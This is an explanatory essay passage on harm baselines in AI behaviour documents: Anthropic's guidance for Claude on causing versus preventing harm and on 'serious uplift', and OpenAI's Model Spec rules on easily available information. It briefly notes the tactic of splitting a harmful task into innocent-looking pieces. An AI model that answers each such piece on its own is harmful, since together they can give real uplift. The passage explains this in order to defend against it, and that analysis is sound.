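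Anthropic also gives Claude a "special responsibility for not itself causing harm". It distinguishes this from preventing harm that Claude hasn't been asked to address, which it wants Claude to do only within many limits. The absolute prohibitions reflect the same distinction. For example, they forbid Claude to help make a biological weapon but don't require it to stop others from making one. Philosophers use the inaction baseline to explain a similar distinction between harming and failing to benefit.

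Even these prohibitions involve a baseline. The one on weapons that could cause mass casualties forbids "serious uplift", and uplift means help beyond what a person already has. As dangerous information becomes public, the same answer could provide less uplift.

Elsewhere, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and choose the response that would be best across all of them, rather than judge each action on its own. It notes that thinking in terms of policies also helps when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Each piece might add almost nothing to what the person could find online, just as each of the ten releases adds only 2 points, but a policy of answering all of them could add a lot.

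Anthropic notes that seizures of power have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and it wants Claude to refuse to help with them, as some of those people would have. A soldier who considers only the difference one refusal makes may decide that refusing is pointless because someone else will step in, and every other soldier may reason the same way. Refusal works as a check only if people, or AI systems, don't excuse themselves this way.

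In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It told the models to answer factual questions where the potential for serious harm was low, as long as the information was "easily available elsewhere online". It also told them to treat instructions for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as hazardous even if the user seemed harmless. In a 2025 version, OpenAI asked its models to try to prevent imminent harm to the user or others, but not by taking action outside the conversation.

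Restricting the availability test to low-stakes questions limits the damage if the baseline moves. The baseline can still move because people post language models' answers online, which may help make information easily available that wasn't before.
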